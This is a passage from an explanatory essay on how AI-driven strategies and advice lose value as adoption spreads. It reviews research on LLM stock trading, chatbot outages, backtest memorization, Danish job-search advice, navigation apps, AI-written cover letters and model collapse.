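The timing fits less well with the spread of ChatGPT as the cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but more than half of the fall in the Sharpe ratio occurred between late 2021 and 2022. Older tools, rather than ChatGPT, may have caused this early decline, since investors could have used them to place similar trades. DistilBART, a much smaller language model, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.26 in the same test.

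The ratios for short periods are also noisy. If daily returns are independent, the standard error is about 2 for late 2021 and about 1.6 for early 2024. A straight line fitted to all four ratios falls by about 1.8 a year, with a standard error of 0.9. There was probably some decline, but its size is very uncertain.

A fixed model can also become out of date. By 2024, GPT-4's training data contained nothing about products, executives or rivals that had appeared since September 2021. Outdated training data should make the model worse at predicting both the first price jump and the drift, while faster trading by other people should reduce only the drift. Tracking how well the model predicts each over time would help to separate these explanations.

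GPT-4's training data may also have included some later text, which would make the earliest months look best. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, the opposite of what a leak would produce.

They call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could have contributed to the decline. The decline was less clear for the strategy that traded on news released during trading hours. Its Sharpe ratio was reliably positive in 2022 and 2023, but not in early 2024.

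Even if chatbots removed much of the drift after headlines, other information may take longer to reach prices. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that fixed models could extract information from old public text, and that this information was associated with companies' later results and stock returns beyond what standard valuation measures captured.

### What happens when chatbots go down

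Copying can explain the decline only if enough investors were using language models to trade. Chatbot outages offer a way to check this, because their timing depends mostly on an AI company's servers and not on the stock market. If trading drops whenever a chatbot goes down, some investors were relying on it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news and for those owned by institutions that trade often, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025).

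Small investors reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) compared five-minute intervals and found that individual investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages and their number of trades was 6.3% lower. The effect remained on days without company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

Analysts who advise investors also seem to rely on chatbots. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that when Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT, analysts there used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

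Chatbots were therefore part of a noticeable share of trading within months of ChatGPT's launch. The true share could be higher than 6%, because some users will have switched to another chatbot or traded without one. But trading volume doesn't show whether users were making the same trades or offsetting ones.

There is some evidence that trades became more alike. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) cites research by Chang and colleagues suggesting that individual investors' trades moved closer to AI-derived signals as ChatGPT spread.

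Cheng and colleagues also found that during chatbot outages, orders moved prices less, returns were less volatile and bid-ask spreads were narrower. These changes would be expected if informed traders left the market, because the remaining orders would be less likely to reflect news. Over longer periods, share prices contained more information when more trading was chatbot-assisted.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses variance ratios to test how quickly prices adjust to news. If successive five-minute price changes are uncorrelated, the variance of ten-minute changes is twice that of five-minute changes, and the ratio is 1. If successive changes have a correlation of 0.1, so that price moves tend to continue, the ratio is 1.1. The study found that these ratios rose during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that prices were adjusting to news more slowly.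 In its theoretical model, adoption first makes prices more accurate and later less accurate, because the users' shared errors start to outweigh the information they add.

These results support one step in the argument for copying, that investors who use chatbots help to move news into prices. A more direct test would check whether the drift after news comes back when the chatbots fail. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes such a test by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic. Their study covers March 2023 to November 2025 and compares how stocks react to news with and without outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of language-model use. Including all three helps because a user who loses one chatbot can switch to another.

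Even this design would miss some copying, because a fund can keep trading through an outage if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers or used a chatbot to help write its trading rules beforehand.

### Hedge funds that adopted early

If language models are using up the profits available from news, the first funds to adopt them should have done well for a while. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much investment companies relied on generative AI and found a sharp rise among hedge funds after ChatGPT's launch. After adjusting for risk, the hedge funds that adopted it earned 3% to 5% a year more than those that did not. Another version of the paper puts the difference at 2% to 4%.

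Other kinds of funds gained nothing from adopting ChatGPT, so access to it was evidently not enough to earn the hedge funds' return. Sheng and colleagues attribute the hedge funds' advantage to staff with AI skills and to ChatGPT's strength at analysing individual companies.

The gap in returns between hedge funds that adopted ChatGPT and those that didn't may overstate what adopters gained. Suppose all hedge funds earn 6% before ChatGPT. Afterwards, adopters earn 7%, and their trading reduces everyone else's return to 4%. The gap is three percentage points, but adopters gained only one.

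How funds use the models also matters. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by the finance professor Sury, describes Man Group, D.E. Shaw and Bridgewater as using AI to read documents, flag oddities and draft explanations, while people make the final decisions. Two funds that use AI this way may trade quite differently. If they use different models, they may also get different readings of the news. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that six leading models disagreed substantially about the same headlines.

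### Memory that looks like decay

Many tests of language models in trading use years covered by the models' training data. A model trained on text from 2024 may have been trained on articles explaining why Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. When it has to decide in a backtest whether to buy Nvidia in January 2023, it can do well by recalling what happened. Its returns then collapse once the test reaches dates after its training data, and a chart of the results looks like rapid alpha decay even if nobody else has ever used the strategy.

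In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, which had training data up to October 2023, and compared their performance in the middle six months of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

The second period also came after language models had spread, so copying could explain these falls. Other tests in the paper suggest that the models were drawing on memory of past events. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other leading models 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on the effects of major events. Li and colleagues also changed the information given to the agents, for example by removing an earnings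 report or replacing real prices with random ones. The agent most prone to relying on memory still made the same prediction 82% of the time.

Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, compared ordinary models with "point-in-time" models, designed to contain no information from after January 2020. Each model managed a portfolio of five large technology stocks. The table shows some of their returns, in percentage points above or below the return from holding the five stocks.

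| | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Largest point-in-time model | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary models lost their advantage, but the point-in-time model did not. If other investors' use of AI had removed the opportunities, both kinds of model should have done worse. The change measures how much the models had memorized, although Benhenda calls it "alpha decay".

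The test is also very noisy because it covers only five stocks and two half-years. Random trades did 10 points worse in the second period, even though random trading doesn't rely on memory. The ordinary models' results fell by more than that, but not by a wide margin.

Remembering past stock moves does not always help a trading agent make better forecasts. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, showing it the companies' names and the dates did not make the forecasts more accurate.

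Researchers can separate the effects of memory and copying by testing models with different training cutoffs on the same months. A model that depends on memory will do well until its own training data end, so a newer model will seem to work for longer. If copying is the cause, performance should fall at about the same time for all models that trade on the same signal. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's test, every month came after GPT-4's training data ended, so that cutoff cannot explain the fall in performance from 2022 to 2024.

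### An estimated half-life of 18 months

Meng and Chen's theoretical paper gives a formula for how fast AI uses up alpha. A signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its excess return, is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ), where δ = Nφρa/λ

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra fading that AI causes. N is the number of institutions, φ is the share of them that use AI, ρ is the extent to which their models make the same errors, a is how heavily they trade on the signal, and λ is price impact.

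Meng and Chen set θ to 0.012, which gives a half-life without AI of 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. They estimate that the half-life is now about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. An 18-month half-life requires θ + δ to be 0.0385, so δ must be 0.0265, or about 2.2 times θ.

In their model, a strategy's average alpha is proportional to 1/(θ + δ), so the change from 58 to 18 months would leave 31% of the original alpha. In the earlier trading model, where the remaining edge is a/(1 + k), this corresponds to a feedback strength k of 2.2, which is more than twice the upper estimate for published strategies.

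The figure is doubtful because the formula describes how long a single mispricing lasts, but Meng and Chen apply it to the fall in a strategy's returns over the years. In their model, if the number of AI users is constant, new mispricings keep arriving and the strategy's average alpha stays the same. They also set θ using McLean and Pontiff's data on published predictors, which measure the long-run fall in returns and already include the effects of human copying.

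The formula for δ is also odd. If ρ is zero, AI has no effect on the half-life under the formula, but the models' forecasts would still contain the same true signal, and funds trading on it would still push prices toward fair value. Price impact is in the denominator, so a mispricing lasts longer when each trade moves the price more. That could make sense if funds traded much more whenever price impact was low, but the formula already has a separate term for how heavily they trade.

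Meng and Chen's evidence for a half-life of about 18 months is circular. They compare their theory with simulated funds, whose portfolios become 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024 and whose alpha falls from 3.6% to 1.0% a year. But they say they calibrated these simulated returns to match a fall in half-life from about 60 months to about 18, so the simulation is not independent evidence for the 18-month figure.

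The values of 0.7 for adoption and 0.6 for shared errors raise a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a companion paper that uses real regulatory filings, Meng and Chen (2026) infer adoption from how much institutions' portfolios have converged. That convergence cannot then also be used as evidence of what adoption does.

Meng and Chen also propose more informative tests. One uses changes in the price of cloud computing, which affect how many funds can afford AI but should have little direct effect on stock returns. Another compares funds that relied heavily on text with other funds, before and after the release of models such as GPT-4. If the text-based funds' alpha fell faster after each release, that would be good evidence that wider access to AI was the cause.

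Until such tests have results, the 18-month figure is best treated as an assumption. Lopez-Lira and Tang's Sharpe ratios halved about once a year, which is a similar speed, but they come from one strategy and cover less than three years.

### Trading agents in 2026

Wang's benchmark, which has the most recent results, tested six language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, none of them among the largest, as agents managing $100,000 accounts. The agents could buy any of 56 large US stocks and made decisions every fifth trading day, using prices, market indicators and recent headlines. Wang replayed January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

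In 91 runs, no agent had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%. In 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. Most of the agents' earnings came from having part of their money invested in a rising market.

The headlines did not clearly improve returns. When Wang removed them from two of the models, the average return changed by −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% range from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines did not clearly hurt returns either.

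Part of the reason is speed. Wang studied returns after headlines about the ten stocks with the most earnings news in 2026. An investor who traded an hour after a headline about earnings or company forecasts gained 0.41% after costs by the next day's close, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero.

A small timing error in a backtest can make a losing rule look profitable. One rule bought a stock after good earnings news and shorted it after bad news. It appeared to earn 32 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because the backtest could trade at 4 p.m. on news that came out that evening. With the correct times, and trades at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

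These results are weak evidence of decay, though they could be read as the end of the decline that began in 2021. Wang tested very large companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found no drift after bad news among the largest third of stocks. When Wang combined headlines from 2020, 2022 and 2026, no type of news reliably predicted the next day's return from the opening. Two of those years came almost entirely before ChatGPT, so there may never have been much profit in these stocks for copying to remove. Repeating Lopez-Lira and Tang's test on small companies in 2025 and 2026 would be more informative.

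Live contests between models avoid both memory and timing errors, because nobody knows the future. But a live trading day cannot be rerun. Wang notes that one contest, LiveTradeBench, lasted only 50 days. He also notes that two runs of the same model in the replays ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so the results of a short contest mostly reflect luck. And if each model trades only a small account, even years of results would not show what happens when a million people use the winning model.

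Wang's agents behaved alike in ways that could matter at that scale. All five models that traded regularly preferred the stocks with the most positive news. In the replay of 2020, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, but only 14% at its low on March 23. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, the average was only 42%. If many investors had been running these agents with real money, the agents' selling in those five weeks would have pushed prices down further.

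## Learned policies that lose value with adoption outside finance

Copying a trading strategy makes it less profitable through its effect on prices, but advice can also lose value where no market price is involved. Advice that helps one job seeker, driver or freelancer may stop helping once everyone has it, because they compete for things that only some of them can have, such as a vacancy, a clear road or an employer's attention.

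### Job-search advice in Denmark

Suppose a website tells an unemployed shop assistant that people with similar experience often find work as hotel receptionists. The shop assistant may face little competition if few others get the tip, but if every unemployed shop assistant in the area gets it, they may all apply to the same few hotels.

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested this on Denmark's official job site, which people on unemployment benefits must visit at least once a week. The experiment covered all 92,098 people receiving these benefits on March 17, 2019.

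One group got recommendations for occupations outside their current search. To choose these, the researchers counted which occupations unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016, listed the five most common moves from each starting occupation, and showed each person up to three of them. A second group saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had already chosen. A third group got both kinds of advice, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

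The researchers also randomised the share of job seekers who got advice in each municipality. The share was zero in ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, 60% in 44, and 90% in the other 44. People often look for work in the next town, so for each person the researchers calculated the share of job seekers who got advice across that person's municipality and those bordering it. This combined share ranged from 10% to 91%.

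The table shows how many more hours people with advice worked over the next year than people without it, after allowing for differences between areas. The average person in the experiment worked 779 hours.

| Share of local job seekers with advice | Recommendations | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +75.6 | +73.0 | +51.6 |
| 50% to 75% | +2.6 | +19.9 | +3.7 |
| Over 75% | −12.7 | −5.8 | −9.8 |

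Both kinds of advice, vacancy counts and recommendations, raised working hours by more than 9% where few people had advice, but the benefit disappeared where most people had it. A simple comparison of everyone with and without advice obscured this difference. It showed a 2.2% gain in hours from vacancy counts and no clear gain from recommendations over the full year.

### What happens to everyone else

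The gap closed partly because people *without* advice did slightly better as more of their neighbours got it. The neighbours were applying for different jobs, which left less competition for the usual ones. Altmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to these effects. Let t be the share of job seekers with advice, from 0 to 1. Their estimates for recommendations imply the following changes in a year's earnings, in Danish kroner, compared with a place where nobody has advice:

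person with advice: 18,412 − 18,283t

person without advice: 7,915t

Weighting the first by t and the second by 1 − t gives the average gain across all job seekers:

average gain: 26,327t − 26,198t²

The overall gain from advice is highest when about half of job seekers have it, at roughly 6,600 kroner per job seeker, or 4.5% of average earnings. The gain is close to zero when everybody has advice. Total profit in the trading model follows the same pattern when traders do not mind risk, and is highest at half the trading size that would eliminate it.

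The formulas make the numbers look more certain than they are. The gain to people without advice is only weakly significant, and no area had a share of exactly 0 or 1. The same calculation for working hours gives a best share closer to 40%.

The explanation also has a weak point. If advice led people to compete with one another, those who received it should have faced more competition as the share of people with advice rose. When very few people had advice, those with recommendations applied to occupations with about half as many applications per vacancy as the control group's. That difference disappeared when the share reached about 64%, but mostly because the control group faced less competition. For people with recommendations, applications per vacancy rose by only about 20% as the share went from zero to 100%, and that increase could be due to chance.

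The recommendations also changed behaviour surprisingly little. In the first four weeks, they raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations from 26.5% to about 27.1%, which seems too small a change to raise working hours by almost 10%. The records may miss some of the change, because people have to register only about two applications a week. Crowding is still the most plausible reason for the lost benefit, but the evidence for crowding is weaker than the evidence that the benefit disappeared.

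### Why this design isolates copying

In finance, researchers usually see only one history of each strategy, so they struggle to separate the effects of copying from those of luck and cheaper trading. In the Danish experiment, the same recommendations went out at the same time in areas with different numbers of copies. If the recommendations had been based on lucky patterns, or had become outdated since 2016, they would have failed in areas with few copies too. The researchers set the number of copies in each area at random, so a strong local economy could not have caused both heavy use and good results.

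Altmann and colleagues checked this with people who were unemployed in March 2018, a year before the experiment. These people's later hours and earnings had no clear relationship with the share of job seekers in their area who would get advice in 2019.

The main limitation is that the low-share results come from few places. At least 60% of job seekers were supposed to get the advice in every municipality except the ten where nobody did, so local shares below 50% could occur almost only in or next to those ten. Repeating the study with more areas at 10%, 20% and 30% would show whether the benefit declines steadily or falls suddenly at some point.

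In a separate experiment, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) found in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* that automatic suggestions of suitable occupations had large positive effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold. This is compatible with the Danish result, because the Danish advice also worked well where few people had it. A successful trial of such advice is therefore weak evidence about giving it to a whole country.

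### Drivers who follow the same app

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a suburb each morning and all use the main road, which takes 30 minutes. A back road would take a single driver 16 minutes. Every 50 drivers who leave the main road make it a minute faster, and every 20 who join the back road make it a minute slower. An app then starts sending its users down the back road.

| App users sent to the back road | Main road (minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Time an app user saves |
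|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| 100 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 200 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 400 | 22 | 36 | −14 |

An app that measured current traffic would stop at 200 users, much as price-responsive traders stop when the edge is too thin. One that relied on last year's traffic would continue past 200, and its users would end up slower than everyone else. Even with live data, apps that all react to the same reading at once could send traffic back and forth, like traders who all retrain together.

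At 200 users, the app no longer gives anyone an advantage, but every driver gets to work four minutes sooner than before it existed. Only the people who live on the back road are worse off. A policy can therefore lose its whole advantage over the alternative and still have made people better off.

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled this trade-off with app users, who know every road, and other drivers, who know little about small ones. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes its results for the Los Angeles road network. As the share of app users rose, total distance driven fell because routes were more efficient. But traffic on small roads grew greatly relative to its low starting level, and many more drivers spent 10 to 20 minutes on them.

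### Simulations of three Italian cities

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips based on GPS records and routes from real navigation services. It raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

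When every driver followed one service, 12% to 14% fewer road segments had any traffic in Florence than with no service, 10% to 14% fewer in Rome, and 4% to 7% fewer in Milan.

The study measured carbon dioxide emissions rather than travel time. Emissions are a rough guide to congestion, since cars burn more fuel in stop-and-go traffic, but they also depend on distance and speed. In light traffic, more use of the services usually meant lower emissions. In heavy traffic, the results differed by city:

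- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70% to 80% of drivers used a service.
- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions all the way to full use, by 19% to 22%. Mapbox and Bing Maps did best at 60% to 70%.
- In Rome, the best share ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's fuel-saving routes. With heavier use, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no service, by between 0.5% and 9.1%.

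Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that Rome did worst because the services sent cars to a few major roads that were already busy. In Milan, the roads they favoured had spare capacity. Google Maps, for example, did best at 40% use in Rome but was still reducing emissions at 100% in Milan.

Using several services did not solve the problem. Their routes overlapped by about 76% on average, and simulations in which drivers used a mixture of services gave similar results to simulations with a single service. Investors face the same difficulty when they buy different models that choose similar trades.

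These simulations probably overstate the harm from crowding. The researchers asked each service for routes on a future date, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to the jams that their own advice created. Real apps can react, at least after a jam starts to form.

The two models also give different results for where the traffic goes. App users moved to small streets in Los Angeles, but to highways and other major roads in the Italian cities. In Florence, those roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36%. Much of this difference may come from the researchers' assumptions about drivers without an app. Thai and colleagues assumed that these drivers hardly know the small roads, so an app can only add traffic there. In the Italian simulations, drivers without an app already used many of the small roads.

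### Evidence from real roads

*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology and found reports of congestion and safety problems in residential areas. The articles show that the problem occurs but not how common it is, because the news rarely covers streets that an app has made quieter.

According to Cornacchia and colleagues, Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City found that Google Maps routes reduced travel time by an average of 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*). That result fits the two-road example, in which an app can help drivers overall even as its users lose their advantage over other drivers.

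The best field evidence comes from an experiment that Google Research ran in ten large US cities over six months. Google Maps worked as usual on some days, and on others it steered some trips away from selected congested stretches onto similar roads that took about as long. Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1%.

Drivers therefore lose some time when an app picks the best route for each of them separately. A company with many users can recover part of that time by spreading them across routes, much like a single owner coordinating many copies of a trading policy. But the experiment changed only the advice, not the number of users. To measure decay directly, researchers would have to vary the share of drivers with an app from city to city, as the Danish researchers did with job advice.

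### Cover letters that anyone can write

A cover letter can help an employer even if it contains no facts about the applicant's ability. Writing one for a particular job takes effort, and people who are suited to the job and serious about it are more likely to make that effort. Economists call such a letter a *costly signal*. An AI tool that writes these letters instantly lets its first users appear to have made the effort. As more people use it, the letters stop being evidence that an applicant is suited to the job or serious about it.

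Suppose an employer gets 100 applications, 20 of them from able workers. Without AI, 80% of the able workers and 10% of the others write a letter tailored to the job. That makes 16 tailored letters from able workers and 8 from others, so a tailored letter has a 67% chance of coming from an able worker. Now let some applicants, able or not, use a tool that always produces a tailored letter:

| Share of applicants using the tool | Chance that a tailored letter is from an able worker |
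|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One in six | 45% |
| Half | 29% |
| All | 20% |

In the bottom row of the table, a tailored letter leaves the employer's estimate that an applicant is able at 20%, the share of all applicants who are able. When one applicant in six uses the tool, the letter has already lost almost half its value, measured by how far it raises that estimate above 20%. Able workers who still write their own letters lose as much as anyone, because the employer cannot tell their letters from those written with the tool.

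Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023.

A language model scored cover letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one responded to the job description. Before ChatGPT, the average score was 5.2. In the last four months of the data it was 7.5, and letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9.

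Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of only about $15. Employers had good reason to give the score less weight. Among the people they hired before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the estimate was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out an effect as large as before.

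The time applicants spent on an application predicted a five-star result nearly as well in 2024 as it had earlier. Effort still mattered, but employers cannot see it directly and could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are best read as a limit, because employers in 2024 still gave letters more than half their former weight. Even in the simulation, total benefits to workers and employers fell by only 1%.

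### How quickly employers stopped trusting the letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of the same tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers compared changes in their cover letters with changes in other freelancers' letters. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more similar to the job description, and the increase was largest for freelancers whose earlier letters were the most generic.

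The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then weakened by 52%, although applicants used the tool for only 17% of applications. The decline began in the first month and lasted through the rest of the data. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without it may have come from ChatGPT, but people who wrote their own letters probably lost out too.

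Employers who had hired recently on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for other employers. Employers also gave 22% more weight to freelancers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers.

It is less clear whether the tool helped its users. Cui and colleagues estimated that access to it raised the chance of a reply by about 5%, but this result did not hold up under plausible changes in their assumptions. They also found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. The study may have covered too few months for such effects to appear, or employers may have found other ways to choose well.

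Other evidence is consistent with this. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%. That is far less than the loss on Freelancer.com, though the studies measured different things.

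Cover letters written with the tool became less useful to employers as more applicants used it, even though its writing did not get worse. The letters imitated a sign of effort that had been informative because most applicants did not bother to produce it. Traders who copy a strategy correct the mispricing it exploits, so other people at least get more accurate prices, but copied letters leave employers knowing less about applicants than before.

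### Models trained on other models' output

Language models can also get worse when developers train them on text that earlier models produced, a problem known as *model collapse*. As in the other cases, wide use of a model changes the data that later models learn from, but model collapse doesn't require competition between users.

Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing. A developer trains a model that reproduces this rate exactly, has it write 1,000 words, and trains the next model only on those. The rare word has a 37% chance of never appearing in them. If it doesn't appear, the second model will never use it, and neither will any model trained on the second one's output. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way over successive generations of models.

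The loss would occur even if only the developer used these models. Other users contribute to the loss only if their AI-written text ends up in the training data. One person's good answer does not make another's worse, and a developer who keeps using an old model gets the same quality as before.

Human data can also fix this problem, though it can't fix a shortage of jobs or roads. Hardt cites research showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise repeated training. For example, if a fifth of each new dataset is human writing, an error inherited from the first model shrinks by about a fifth each round, and after ten rounds it is about a tenth of its original size. Human writing can also reintroduce rare words that were lost.

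In the other cases, fresh data would help much less. Newer Danish employment records might show that receptionist jobs had become crowded, but they would not create more openings. A letter-writing tool trained only on the best human letters would make the problem worse, because its letters would be even harder to tell from genuine ones.

### What is scarce, who responds and how fast

| Case | What is scarce | Who responds | How fast |
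|---|---|---|---|
| Job advice | Vacancies | Other job seekers | Weeks to months |
| Route guidance | Space on the road | Drivers and their apps | Minutes |
| Cover letters | Believable evidence of effort | Employers | About a month |
| Model collapse | Human data in the training set | Developers, when they next train | One training round at a time |

Drivers have the best chance of noticing that many others have made the same choice, because a jam is visible and an app can measure it within minutes. Danish job seekers could not see who else had received the same tip, and a rejection weeks later would not have told them how many people had applied. They seem to have adjusted anyway, since the differences in competition were smaller over the full year than in the first four weeks.

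By responding quickly to the AI-written letters, employers protected themselves but harmed applicants, including those who had not used the tool. In the other two competitive cases, some people who did not follow the advice benefited. Danish job seekers without advice seem to have earned slightly more when their neighbours received it, and drivers who stay on the main road save time when others leave. A company that surveyed only its own users would miss these effects on non-users.

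## Which learned policies should degrade, and what limits it

People should expect a learned policy to lose value as it spreads when four conditions hold:

1. Its users compete for something scarce, such as mispriced shares or job vacancies.
2. The environment responds to what all the users do together, as prices and employers do.
3. The copies act alike, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.
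4. The copies adapt more slowly than the environment.

The first three are enough to cause some loss, and the fourth makes it worse. In the earlier trading model, fifteen copies kept some of the edge if they responded to the price but lost money if they did not.

The conditions apply to a particular use of a model. A language model that translates a tenant's letter to a landlord remains just as helpful when every tenant in the city has it. If the same model writes applications for a single vacant flat, it gives nobody an advantage once every applicant uses it.

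### Four systems

| | Users compete | Environment responds | Copies act alike | Copies adapt more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-trading model | Yes | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| House-bidding model | Yes | Yes | Probably | Sometimes |
| Mammogram reader | No | Hardly | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Coding assistant | Rarely | Slowly | Yes | Makes little difference |

A stock-trading model may not meet the second condition if its users trade too little to move prices, and may not meet the third if their trades differ enough.

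A bidding model can lose its whole advantage when a second bidder uses it. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, but ordinary buyers will pay at most $188,000. In an open auction, one investor with an accurate model can win at just over $188,000 and gain almost $12,000. Two investors with the same model bid each other up to $200,000, and neither gains. Copying also makes the model's mistakes more expensive. If the model mistakenly values the house at $210,000, a single user still pays about $188,000, but two users push the price to $210,000 and the winner loses $10,000.

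Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied house buying in four southern US states. Counties there digitized their housing records at different times, and the digital records made it cheaper for investors to value houses by algorithm. Prices dipped slightly in the first year after a county's switch and were noticeably higher after about three years. This fits an advantage that shrinks as rivals arrive, but higher prices are only indirect evidence that investors' profits fell.

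Software that reads mammograms does not meet the first two conditions. Finding one woman's tumour does not make another's harder to find, and tumours don't change to avoid detection. In a randomised Swedish trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in wider use. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's national programme. In a German study of 463,094 women, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The Danish and German comparisons were not randomised, so other differences may explain part of the gains.

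Women called back for follow-up tests compete for appointments, so software that called back many more women could lengthen the queue for everyone. In Germany, however, clinics called back slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3). Hospitals that use the same software may also all miss the same kind of unusual tumour. That is a serious risk, but the software doesn't become less accurate at one hospital because others install it.

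A coding assistant rarely meets the first condition. If it can fix a bug in one hospital's booking system, it can fix the same bug for another hospital just as well. It would meet the condition if a thousand developers used it to build the same budgeting app and then competed for customers.

Coding assistants tend to make the same choices. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research by Twist and colleagues in which the Python library NumPy appeared in up to 48% of the models' answers, even when alternatives may have been more suitable. The models also chose Python for 58% of tasks where speed was critical, although languages such as Rust may be better for these. The paper hypothesizes that adoption makes the assistants *better* at what they already do well, because programmers write more Python when the assistants are good at it, and the new code becomes training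 data for the next assistants. The cited figures are evidence of the models' preferences, but not of a change in the languages people use.

### A formula that traders made more accurate

The Black-Scholes formula for pricing options is the best-documented case of a model becoming more accurate because people adopted it. A call option, for example, gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a set price.

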